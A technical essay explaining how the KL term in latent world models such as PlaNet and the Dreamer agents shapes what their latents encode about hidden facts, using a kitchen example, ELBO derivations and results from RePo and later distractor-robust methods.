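# The KL term in latent world models: what it makes them encode, and what that means for reading their beliefs

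## Latent world models, their prior and posterior, and the evidence lower bound

A world model is a learned model of an environment. It predicts an agent's next observation and reward from the agent's past observations and actions. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error, which is slow in a real environment and can be dangerous for a robot. Researchers build world models so that an agent can practise inside the model instead, provided the model is good enough.

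A *latent* world model predicts through internal variables that it learns, called latents, rather than predicting future images directly from past ones. Latents are much smaller than images, so an agent can practice inside the model using little compute. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) could simulate 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor because none of them required generating images.

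The model learns what its latents stand for entirely from the training loss, which has two main parts. The reconstruction part favours latents from which the model can reproduce the current observation. The KL term penalises the difference between two probability distributions over the same latent: the prior, which the model computes before the observation arrives, and the posterior, which it computes afterwards. The penalty is simple to write down, but its effect on how the latents represent facts that the observation does not show is harder to work out.

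### Hidden facts and belief states

Two people share a flat. One of them walks into the kitchen in the morning and wants to know whether the milk has run out, but the fridge door is closed, so nothing in view settles the matter. Before looking around, the tenant puts the chance that the milk is gone at one half. Then an empty carton turns up in the bin. Empty cartons lie in that bin on 90% of the mornings when the milk has run out, and on 10% of the mornings when it has not (somebody threw an old one away late). Bayes' rule gives

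$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

so the tenant should now be 90% sure that the milk is gone, with the fridge still closed.

Whether the milk is gone is a *hidden fact*, a feature of the environment's state that the current observation does not show. An environment with hidden facts is partially observable. The standard formal description of such an environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the environment's state $w_t$ from the agent's observation $o_t$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door but could be in many different places, each of which may require a different action.

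The tenant's 90% is a small *belief state*. In general the belief state $b_t$ is the probability distribution over the environment's true state, given all observations and actions so far. It obeys a recursion:

$$b_t(w) \;\propto\; p(o_t \mid w)\,\sum_{w'} p(w \mid w', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(w').$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the agent's action $a_{t-1}$. The factor in front then corrects the result with the new observation. If the tenant buys milk, the sum alone changes the belief before the tenant looks at anything.

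Murphy explains that the belief state is a sufficient statistic for the optimal policy, so an agent that has it can discard the raw history without losing anything it needs to act optimally. But computing the belief state and the resulting policy exactly is "wildly intractable" in general, according to Murphy, even for an agent that already knows how its environment works, so practical agents must use approximations.

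Even simple benchmarks contain hidden facts. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) trained an agent called PlaNet on six simulated control tasks using only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. In one task, the agent has to swing a pole upright on a cart that can roll out of view because the camera is fixed. In all six, a single image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving.

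### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a design that several generations of later Dreamer agents kept. An RSSM has two kinds of internal state. The *memory* $h_t$ is a vector that a recurrent network computes deterministically, and it summarises the history before the current observation. The *latent* $z_t$ is a random sample. PlaNet drew it from a 30-dimensional Gaussian; from the second Dreamer on, it is a set of categorical variables, each with a fixed list of possible values.

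Five components connect these states to the world. The sign $\sim$ means "sampled from".

| Component | Formula | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Memory update | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | The previous memory, latent and action |
| Prior | $z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$ | The memory only |
| Posterior (the encoder) | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ | The memory and the current observation |
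| Decoder | $o_t \sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | The memory and the latent |
| Reward head | $r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | The memory and the latent |

Only the encoder receives the observation $o_t$. It outputs the sample $z_t$, which the next memory update takes as input, so all information about observations in the memory came through earlier latents. Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet this way to prevent any deterministic shortcut from the input image to its reconstruction. The decoder receives both the memory and the current latent, so the latent doesn't need to repeat what the memory already contains.

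PlaNet's state combines a deterministic part with a random part. A purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures at once, and a purely random state adds noise at every step to the information the model has to retain. In principle, a purely random model could learn to set the noise to zero for that information, but Hafner and colleagues warn that the optimiser may never find that solution. When they trained PlaNet with each part removed in turn, both parts mattered on all six tasks, and the agent did not learn without the random part. One explanation they offer is partial observability: the starting state is partly hidden, so the task looks random to the agent even though the simulator is deterministic.

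Some terms used for the RSSM imply more than its equations establish. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation of a widely used software library, calls the memory $h_t$ the "belief". Murphy likewise compares $h_t$ to the predictive belief state, the belief just before the new observation comes in. But a belief state is a distribution over states of the environment, while $h_t$ is a list of numbers computed from past actions and past *samples*. These numbers may encode such a distribution, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

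Notation also varies between papers. The PlaNet paper uses $s_t$ for the latent. The first Dreamer paper swaps $p$ and $q$, so that $p$ marks the encoder, and later Dreamer papers use $x_t$ for the observation. The table above follows the more common convention, described in Oh (2026), *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, in which $q$ is inference that draws on an observation and $p$ is prediction without one.

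### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

PlaNet had no learned policy. At every step it sampled 1,000 candidate action sequences, predicted the reward of each in latent space, kept the best 100, and sampled again around those. After ten rounds, it took the first action of the resulting sequence. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) replaced this search with a policy that learns inside the world model. Their agent, Dreamer, averaged a score of 823 across 20 visual control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet.

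DreamerV2, the 2020 agent with categorical latents, reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran its successor, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. They published the journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in *Nature* in 2025.

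The Dreamer line stopped using the RSSM with Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Dreamer 4 compresses video with one network and predicts the compressed frames with another, a transformer that learns to remove noise. No KL term ties a prior to a posterior in this world model, so arguments about the term do not apply to it directly. The RSSM remains in use elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the RSSM's equations as a common structure for latent world models, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes DreamerV3 as representative of the class.

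### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The KL in "KL term" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, weighted by each outcome's probability under $q$. For continuous latents, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

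The tenant supplies a case with two outcomes. Before the carton, the probabilities of "milk gone" and "milk left" were 0.5 and 0.5. Afterwards they were 0.9 and 0.1. So

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information used with the natural logarithm. One nat is 1.44 bits, where a bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, so the carton moved the tenant's belief by about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the result to 0.511 nats. The KL term in a world model always has the posterior first and the prior second.

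### Deriving the bound

A model of sequences should give high probability to the sequences that occur. For a recorded run of $T$ steps, with the agent's actions taken as fixed, we want to maximise the log-likelihood $\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})$. The RSSM explains observations through latents, so its likelihood is a sum over every possible sequence of latents. No computer can carry out that sum for a network of realistic size. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood that is easier to compute, called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO.

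Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, begin from the version for a single observation and then extend it to sequences, because under partial observability one observation does not contain everything needed to infer its latent. For the RSSM the derivation goes as follows. The model's joint probability of observations and latents is a product over time steps,

$$p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid h_t)\, p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t),$$

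where the earlier latents and actions fix each $h_t$. The encoder also defines a distribution over whole latent sequences,

$$q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

Start from the likelihood, and multiply and divide by the encoder's distribution inside the integral. This changes nothing, but it turns the integral into an average over latents that the encoder can sample:

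$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \ln \int p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})\, dz_{1:T} = \ln \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})}{q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T})}\right].$$

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside can therefore only lower the value:

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln \frac{p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})}{q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T})}\right].$$

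Now insert the two products. Logarithms turn products into sums, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(z_t \mid h_t) - \ln q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\right].$$

Take one time step and hold the earlier latents fixed, which also fixes $h_t$. Averaging the last two terms over $z_t$, drawn from $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, gives minus the KL divergence from the definition above. The bound becomes

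$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\,\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

At each step, the bound adds a reconstruction term for the observation and subtracts the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Predicting rewards adds a term $\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ of the same kind as the reconstruction term. Hafner and colleagues describe the DreamerV2 world model as a sequential variational autoencoder, a network that encodes its input into sampled latents and reconstructs it from them, with a prior that changes over time. The Dreamer agents optimise a modified version of this bound. They put a floor under the KL term (free bits) and, from DreamerV2 on, weight its effects on the prior and posterior separately (KL balancing).

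### How much the bound gives away

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the ELBO lies below the log-likelihood and gives no figure for the difference. The product rule of probability does. The joint probability of observations and latents equals the probability of the observations times the probability of the latents given the observations:

$$p(o_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})\; p(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}).$$

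The last factor is the *true posterior*, the distribution over latents that Bayes' rule would give under the model. Put this product into the bound in place of the joint probability. The likelihood does not depend on the latents, so it comes out of the average, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \,\|\, p(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T})\big).$$

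The evidence lower bound falls short of the log evidence by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. The bound would be tight if the encoder matched that posterior exactly.

There are now two divergences, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. The KL *term*, which appears in the loss, compares the encoder with the prior. The *shortfall* compares the encoder with the true posterior, and nobody can compute it for a real model. The kitchen example is small enough to compute both. Its model covers a single step and has one latent, which stands for whether the milk is gone. The prior is 0.5, and the decoder has the right frequencies for the carton, 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of seeing the carton is then 0.5, and its log-likelihood is $-0.693$ nats. Here is how three encoders score after the carton appears.

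| Encoder's probability that the milk is gone | Reconstruction | KL term | ELBO | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ignores the carton) | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 (follows Bayes' rule) | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | −0.127 | 0.637 | −0.764 | 0.071 |

The encoder in the first row has a KL penalty of zero and the worst score. The overconfident encoder reconstructs best, but its KL penalty is larger than the gain in reconstruction. The optimal encoder moves away from the prior exactly as far as the evidence warrants.

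This example holds the model fixed and varies only the encoder. Real training changes the encoder, prior and decoder together, which also changes the true posterior, because the prior and decoder define it. The KL term can therefore fall either because the prior predicts the posterior better or because the posterior takes less information from the observation. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge both effects in the DreamerV2 paper, where the KL loss trains the prior towards the representations and regularises the representations towards the prior.

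### Two meanings of "posterior"

Papers on world models usually call the encoder's output, $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, the "posterior". A statistician would reserve that word for the result of Bayes' rule. Below, "posterior" always means the encoder's distribution, and "true posterior" means the Bayesian one.

The two differ partly because they condition on different observations. *Filtering* estimates a latent from past and present observations only, while *smoothing* also uses later ones. Suppose the tenant opens the fridge in the evening and finds an old, half-full carton. The morning's 90% was a sound filtering estimate, but the smoothing estimate for that morning is now close to zero. The true posterior in the ELBO conditions on the entire sequence $o_{1:T}$, so it is a smoothing distribution, whereas the RSSM's encoder filters. Hafner and colleagues chose filtering for PlaNet because a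 planner has no access to future images, and they mention that one could use the full smoothing posterior during training. With a filtering encoder, part of the shortfall, called the conditioning gap, can remain however well the encoder learns.

The belief state is a distribution over states of the environment, while both posteriors are distributions over the model's latents, so neither posterior is the belief state. In the kitchen example, we stipulated that the latent stood for the milk, but in a trained model, what a latent stands for has to be determined empirically.

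### The state in training, in action and in imagination

The model trains on recorded experience. DreamerV2 used batches of 50 sequences, each 50 steps long. At each step, the model updates its memory, the prior network computes the prior from that memory, and the encoder computes the posterior from the memory and the recorded image. A sample from the posterior goes to the decoder and the reward head, and then into the next memory update. The prior enters the loss only through the KL term, so without that term it would not be trained.

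In the standard bound, the KL term trains the random part of the dynamics to predict only one step ahead, from a state that an observation has just corrected, as Hafner and colleagues point out in the PlaNet paper. They tried adding a loss that trained predictions over several steps. It helped some other models but slightly lowered the RSSM's performance, and the final agent did not use it.

When the agent acts, it also receives an observation at each step, so the latent again comes from the posterior. In DreamerV3, the policy picks an action directly from $h_t$ and $z_t$, without searching over futures or needing the decoder. Lee and colleagues gave their policy past observations and actions instead of the latent, because they were concerned that access to the latent state would lead to over-optimistic behaviour.

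During imagination, the model generates a sequence of *imagined states* without observations. The rollout starts from a posterior state computed on recorded experience. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the memory updates, and the latent comes from the prior. DreamerV2 repeats this for 15 steps. Because no images correct the imagined states, an error in one step carries into the next. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined states but has to act on posterior states, which works only if the two are similar, and the KL term keeps them similar.

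The papers show predictions that look accurate for much longer than 15 steps. DreamerV3 predicts the next 45 frames from five images, taken in a maze or of a four-legged robot, and the list of actions that followed, and a person can compare these frames with the real video. But pictures are only indirect evidence of what a model has kept, because a decoder could draw a plausible corridor even if no state had recorded what lies behind the last corner.

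### Probes

A more direct method is the *probe*, a small supervised model trained to predict a chosen fact from a frozen network's internal states. The correct answers come from outside the network, usually from the simulator. An appendix to the PlaNet paper contains an early example, though it does not use the word. Hafner and colleagues froze a trained agent's dynamics model and fitted small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards. Most of this information was present in the latent space, and it remained in imagined states beyond PlaNet's 12-step planning horizon.

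Velocity is a hidden fact by the definition above, since no still image shows it. So the RSSM keeps at least some of what the current observation leaves out. But velocity is an easy case, because two neighbouring frames are enough to recover it and the very next image depends on it, so the reconstruction term immediately rewards keeping it. The milk in a closed fridge is a harder case, because it may affect nothing in view for hours.

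A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model's own predictions depend on it. If a probe fails, the fact may be missing from the states, or it may be encoded in a form too complex for a probe of that size and type to decode.

That ambiguity matters for judging the KL term, which penalizes the model whenever an observation moves the posterior away from the prior. Every fact the memory holds about the outside world came in through observations subject to this penalty. The penalty might teach a model to drop facts that its current observation does not show. It might instead teach the model to track them, since a prior that keeps track of the fridge will be less wrong when somebody opens the door. Or it might leave such facts in memory, but in a form that a probe cannot read.

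## The view that the KL term strips information out of the latent

People often describe the KL term as a filter. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), whose driving agent *Dreamer-SAC* is built on an RSSM, write that the term keeps the encoder from "extracting irrelevant information from observations". On this view, the term penalizes whatever information the encoder takes from an image, so details that don't help predict images or rewards should disappear. Hidden facts seem especially likely to be lost, since the image the decoder has to reconstruct doesn't show them.

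There is a precise version of this view, and it is a theorem. But the theorem is narrower than the description suggests.

### What the average KL term measures

Fix one value of the memory $h_t$. Many different observations could follow it, and the encoder gives a posterior for each. Average these posteriors, weighting each observation by how often it follows that memory:

$$\bar q(z_t \mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t \mid h_t}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\big].$$

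This averaged posterior is the best guess about the latent that anyone could make from the memory alone. Now split the log-ratio inside the KL term by multiplying and dividing by it:

$$\ln\frac{q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)}{p(z_t \mid h_t)} = \ln\frac{q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)}{\bar q(z_t \mid h_t)} + \ln\frac{\bar q(z_t \mid h_t)}{p(z_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Average both sides over latents, observations and memories. The first part on the right becomes the mutual information between $z_t$ and $o_t$ given $h_t$, written $I(z_t; o_t \mid h_t)$. It measures how much the latent reveals about the observation to someone who already has the memory. The last ratio does not contain $o_t$, so averaging over observations turns it into an ordinary KL divergence between $\bar q$ and $p$. The result is

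$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\big] = I(z_t; o_t \mid h_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h_t}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(z_t \mid h_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big].$$

The average KL term is an amount of information plus a mismatch between the averaged posterior and the prior. In the kitchen example, the tenant ends up at 90% on mornings with a carton in the bin and at 10% on the equally common mornings without one. The average is 50%, which matches the prior, so the whole 0.368 nats is information. If the prior had been 80%, the average KL would have been 0.591 nats. The extra 0.223 nats would be mismatch, because the tenant would have learned no more from the bin.

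Training the prior can remove the mismatch without discarding anything from the latent. It cannot remove the information. With the best possible prior, the KL term is exactly a charge on what the latent takes from the current observation, and the only way left to reduce it is to take less. That is the strongest case for the filter view. (One caveat is that recorded data rarely contain the same memory twice, so a prior that memorised the recordings could also lower the training loss.)

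Hoffman and Johnson (2016) published this identity in *ELBO surgery* for an autoencoder with a fixed Gaussian prior and no time steps. They also measured the two parts on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With a ten-dimensional latent, the average KL was 19.17 nats, of which 10.82 were information and 8.35 were mismatch. With a two-dimensional latent, the average KL was 7.41 nats, nearly all of it information.

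These numbers are evidence against the view that the KL term strips much information out of the latent. The latent could carry at most $\ln 60{,}000$, or about 11.0 nats, of information about which image it encoded, which is enough to identify one image in the set. The ten-dimensional model came close to that limit, so it incurred almost the maximum penalty for this information and kept almost everything that distinguished one image from another. Hoffman and Johnson expected this result because the pressure to make the encodings overlap is probably weak compared with the pressure to reconstruct. The KL term removes information only when keeping it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

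### The price of a detail

An appendix to the first Dreamer paper starts from the idea of a charge and arrives at the loss. Hafner and colleagues begin with an *information bottleneck*, an objective that rewards a representation for being informative about one thing and penalises it for being informative about another. In the notation used here, it is

$$\max\; I\big(z_{1:T}; (o_{1:T}, r_{1:T}) \mid a_{1:T}\big) - \beta\, I\big(z_{1:T}; i_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}\big),$$

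where $i_t$ is the index of a recorded image in the dataset and $\beta$ sets the price. The latents should be able to predict the sequence of observations and rewards, while carrying little information about exactly which recorded images the encoder received.

Neither quantity can be computed, so Hafner and colleagues bound each one. For the first, they replace the unknown true distribution of observations and rewards given latents with the learned decoder and reward head. A learned substitute can only do worse on average, so the reconstruction and reward terms are a lower bound, up to a constant. For the second, they write the information as a sum over time steps of log-ratios between the encoder and the true distribution of the next latent given the previous state and action. Replacing that true distribution with the learned prior can only make the total larger, so the resulting sum of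 KL terms is an upper bound. The gap between this bound and the information is the mismatch from the identity above.

Together the two bounds give reconstruction plus reward prediction minus $\beta$ times the KL term. At $\beta = 1$ this is the evidence lower bound again. Dreamer used $\beta = 1$ for continuous control and $\beta = 0.1$ for Atari games and the DeepMind Lab mazes, so the penalty on information was one tenth as large in the games and mazes.

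Suppose encoding one more detail in the latent raises the KL term by $c$ nats. This improves the objective only if it raises the expected log-likelihood of observations and rewards by more than $\beta c$, after counting any effect on later steps. For example, suppose a lamp in the image is on or off at random in every frame. Recording its state raises the KL term by $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Let the decoder treat each pixel as a Gaussian with variance one, and let the lamp change the value of each of its pixels by one unit. If the latent omits the lamp's state, the decoder's best prediction is halfway between on and off, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1/8 of a nat per pixel. Recording the state of a four-pixel lamp therefore raises the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats, so at $\beta = 1$ the best encoder leaves it out. With twenty pixels the gain is 2.5 nats, and the best encoder includes it.

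The model encodes a lamp if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the KL term, whether or not the lamp matters. If the small lamp is a warning light and the large one is decoration, the model keeps the decoration and drops the warning light, unless the reward depends strongly enough on the warning light to make up for its size. Calling the information that the KL term removes "irrelevant" therefore assumes that information is unimportant whenever it lowers the rest of the loss too little to be kept.

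Hafner and colleagues also conclude from the same derivation that, because the KL penalty applies at each time step, the model should reconstruct an image from information it extracted earlier as far as possible, and use the current image only when necessary. They expect this to encourage the model to learn long-term dependencies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the KL term only removes information.

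### Posterior collapse

In the extreme case, called *posterior collapse*, the encoder outputs the prior whatever the observation is. The KL term is then zero, and the latent is noise that the decoder learns to ignore. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) credit Bowman and colleagues (2015) with documenting the problem in detail, for autoencoders with recurrent decoders. These decoders generate a sequence one element at a time and receive all the earlier elements as input.

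The usual explanation is that the problem starts early in training, when the encoder's output carries little information about the data. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to copy the prior, which makes the KL penalty zero. This explanation suggests remedies that ease the penalty, such as raising its weight gradually or using free bits.

Chen and colleagues argue that bad optimisation is only part of the story, and that a latent can be empty even at the optimum. Their argument uses the shortfall, the divergence between the encoder and the true posterior. Averaged over the data, the negative of the bound is

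$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a data point. Take a decoder powerful enough to model the data perfectly without the latent. If it ignores the latent, the first part is as small as it can be. The second part is zero, because an observation reveals nothing about a latent that had no influence on it. The true posterior is then just the prior, which the encoder can easily copy. A model that does use its latent can at best match the first part, and it pays something in the second, since practical encoders never match the true posterior exactly. So the model with the empty latent scores better.

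By the same reasoning, the latent holds only the kinds of information that the decoder can't model another way. Chen and colleagues used this deliberately. They gave a decoder access to a small window of neighbouring pixels, so that it could model texture locally and would need the latent only for overall shape. On MNIST, the latent carried 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits for the same model without the window. The reconstructed digits kept their overall structure but sometimes changed in stroke width.

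Chen and colleagues' experiment on small colour photographs is more informative. The latent often lost part of the colour, plausibly because the decoder could predict colour well from neighbouring pixels. When they gave the decoder only a greyscale version of those pixels, colour returned to the latent. They had changed only the decoder's access to neighbouring colour, keeping the photographs and the form of the KL term the same.

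### The memory as the other route

In an RSSM, the decoder gets information from the memory as well as the latent. If the memory records that there was an empty carton in the bin a minute ago, the current latent can leave the carton out without the decoder losing any information.

The RSSM differs from Chen and colleagues' decoder in two ways. First, their decoder received neighbouring pixels directly, but the RSSM's memory receives information about past images only through earlier latents. If every latent collapsed, the memory would contain only the agent's own actions. An RSSM that reconstructs changing scenes therefore can't leave its latents empty all the time, though it can at steps where nothing unexpected happens. Second, the RSSM's prior receives the memory, so repeating the memory's contents in the latent would not increase the KL term, as long as the prior can express the repetition.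 So the term doesn't push such facts out of the latent, though it doesn't reward including them.

This exposes the main weakness of the filter view as a claim about hidden facts. The information in the identity is conditional on $h_t$, so the charge falls only on what is new given the memory. Let $w$ be any fact about the environment. What the model's full state reveals about it splits in two:

$$I\big((h_t, z_t); w\big) = I(h_t; w) + I(z_t; w \mid h_t).$$

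Given the memory, the latent can gain information about $w$ only through the current observation, so the last part is at most $I(z_t; o_t \mid h_t)$, which is at most the average KL term at that step. The KL term at step $t$ doesn't limit the first part. If the KL is zero, the latest observation added no information, but the memory may still hold the fact in full.

While the tenant stands looking at a closed fridge door, no new information comes in, so a model of the scene would have a KL term near zero. The model could still encode the 90% from the carton. Neither the small KL nor the lack of any trace of the milk in $z_t$ alone would show that the model had no information about the milk.

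The filter view is still partly right, because the KL term penalizes information when it first enters the latent. The KL terms summed over a sequence limit how much the latents, and therefore the memory, can contain about the observations. If the encoder left the carton out of the latent while it was visible, the memory cannot recover it later. But once the carton is in the memory, the KL term does not penalize keeping it there.

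### Removing pixel reconstruction

With pixel reconstruction in the loss, it is hard to see how much the charge removes, because almost anything large in the image pays for itself. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, took the pixels out. They kept the RSSM and trained it to predict rewards under a limit on the KL term. In the notation used here, the objective is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

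The algorithm adjusts the weight $\beta$ during training to meet the target $\varepsilon$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 3 nats for most tasks. If a television is playing in the background, the encoder could put the programme into the latent, but the prior cannot predict what comes on next, so the KL term would be high in every frame. Nothing in the objective now offsets that penalty, since the programme doesn't affect the reward.

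Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks with natural videos playing behind the agent. RePo learned faster than Dreamer and five other methods on all six tasks, and ended with higher scores. They also tested a real wheeled robot in a furnished room with two televisions showing random YouTube videos. RePo reached the goal 62.5% of the time and Dreamer never did, but they trained each method only twice. A separate image decoder trained on RePo's frozen latents could reconstruct the agent but little of the background.

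The method could go wrong if the latent simply copied the total reward. To check for this, they added a scoreboard to the scene that displayed the total so far. The decoder recovered the positions of the agent's joints but not the score, and performance was nearly unchanged (873 with the scoreboard, 869 without).

When the limit $\varepsilon$ was too small, the latent lost information that the task required, and reward prediction got worse. So the KL term can strip out useful facts if it is weighted heavily enough. Even at a good setting, RePo keeps only what bears on the reward, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation. If the milk never affected the reward, this kind of training would not push the model to keep track of it.

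RePo removes reconstruction and tightens the limit on information at the same time, so it does not isolate the effect of the KL term. Hafner and colleagues had already tried removing reconstruction alone, training Dreamer only on rewards with the usual KL term, and found it insufficient. RePo's ablations suggest that the limit matters, but they don't show how much information the latent would still lose if reconstruction were restored.

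### What later work found

Later results for RePo have been mixed. In *Realistic ManiSkill*, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, a robot arm manipulates objects in front of photorealistic indoor scenes that change between episodes but stay fixed within each one. Zhu and colleagues reported that RePo learned all three tasks well. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, reported much lower scores for it on two of them and described it as sensitive to hyperparameters. Their own method, HRSSM, which also avoids pixel reconstruction, did better. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, reused those scores and added DreamerV3 in two sizes and a new method called VIBES.

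| Model | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePo | 1.7 million | 83 | 92 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |

On these numbers, a DreamerV3 that reconstructs every pixel beats RePo easily. I would not read too much into the exact gaps, though.

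DreamerV3 scored 138 on Turn Faucet in Sun and colleagues' run and 851 in Freed and colleagues' run, which used a larger model, so implementation and model size can matter as much as the choice of loss.

The evidence against pixel reconstruction is stronger when the background moves. On control tasks with video backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera, Freed and colleagues measured an average score of 277 for the larger DreamerV3 and 701 for VIBES. When they added a pixel-reconstruction loss to VIBES's own architecture, its average fell to 417. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) similarly reports that Dreamer did about as well as its rivals on clean backgrounds but made little progress on natural video. This may be because the KL term penalizes information that the model can't predict from its memory. A fixed scene incurs that penalty once per episode, after which the memory can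 supply it, whereas a video adds unpredictable detail with every frame.

*Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (2024) improved on RePo's limit by adding a penalty aimed at features that the agent's actions don't help to predict. Scores rose considerably on the harder distractor tasks. Dropping reconstruction also has drawbacks in richer environments. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction scored lower than the original on Crafter, a demanding benchmark. *Dreamer-CDP* closed the gap by adding a different prediction target, not by restricting information more tightly.

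Freed and colleagues also examined what the latents retained on the ManiSkill tasks. For each frame, they found the five most similar latent states from other episodes and measured what share came from the same background scene. If the latents contained no information about the background, that share would be about 1%. On Lift Cube, it was 8% for VIBES and 41% for the larger DreamerV3. DreamerV3's latents were still organised largely by scenery irrelevant to the task, even though it trains with a KL term. Freed and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which gives the model an incentive to "remember everything" in its history that helps to predict pixels.

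## The view that the KL term teaches the model to track what it cannot see

On the opposite reading, the KL term is part of the model's incentive to remember everything that helps to predict pixels. That incentive preserves useless scenery, but it should also preserve useful hidden facts. The prior is computed from memory alone, so the KL term is larger than necessary whenever an observation reveals something that the memory could have predicted but did not. A model that keeps track of hidden facts should therefore end up with a lower loss.

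### What a forgotten fact costs

Suppose the tenant opens the fridge an hour after looking in the bin. The encoder's input now shows whether there is milk, so its posterior is certain, and the KL term reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the prior probability of whatever the tenant found. If the memory has lost what was in the bin, the prior is 50% and the term is 0.693 nats whether or not there is milk. If the memory has kept it, then on a morning with a carton in the bin the prior probability that the milk is gone is 90%. The term is then 0.105 nats when the milk is gone and 2.303 nats when it is not, which averages 0.325. Mornings without a carton give the same average, so remembering what was in the bin lowers the average KL term by 0.368 nats.

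The tenant's encoder had already incurred a penalty of 0.368 nats, the same size as the saving, for moving from 50% to 90%. The saving equals the information that the memory holds about the fridge, and the memory can't hold more of it than the latent took from the bin. So if the KL term has the same weight at every step, the saving from remembering can at most offset the penalty for recording. With no other term in the loss, a model would do at least as well by recording nothing.

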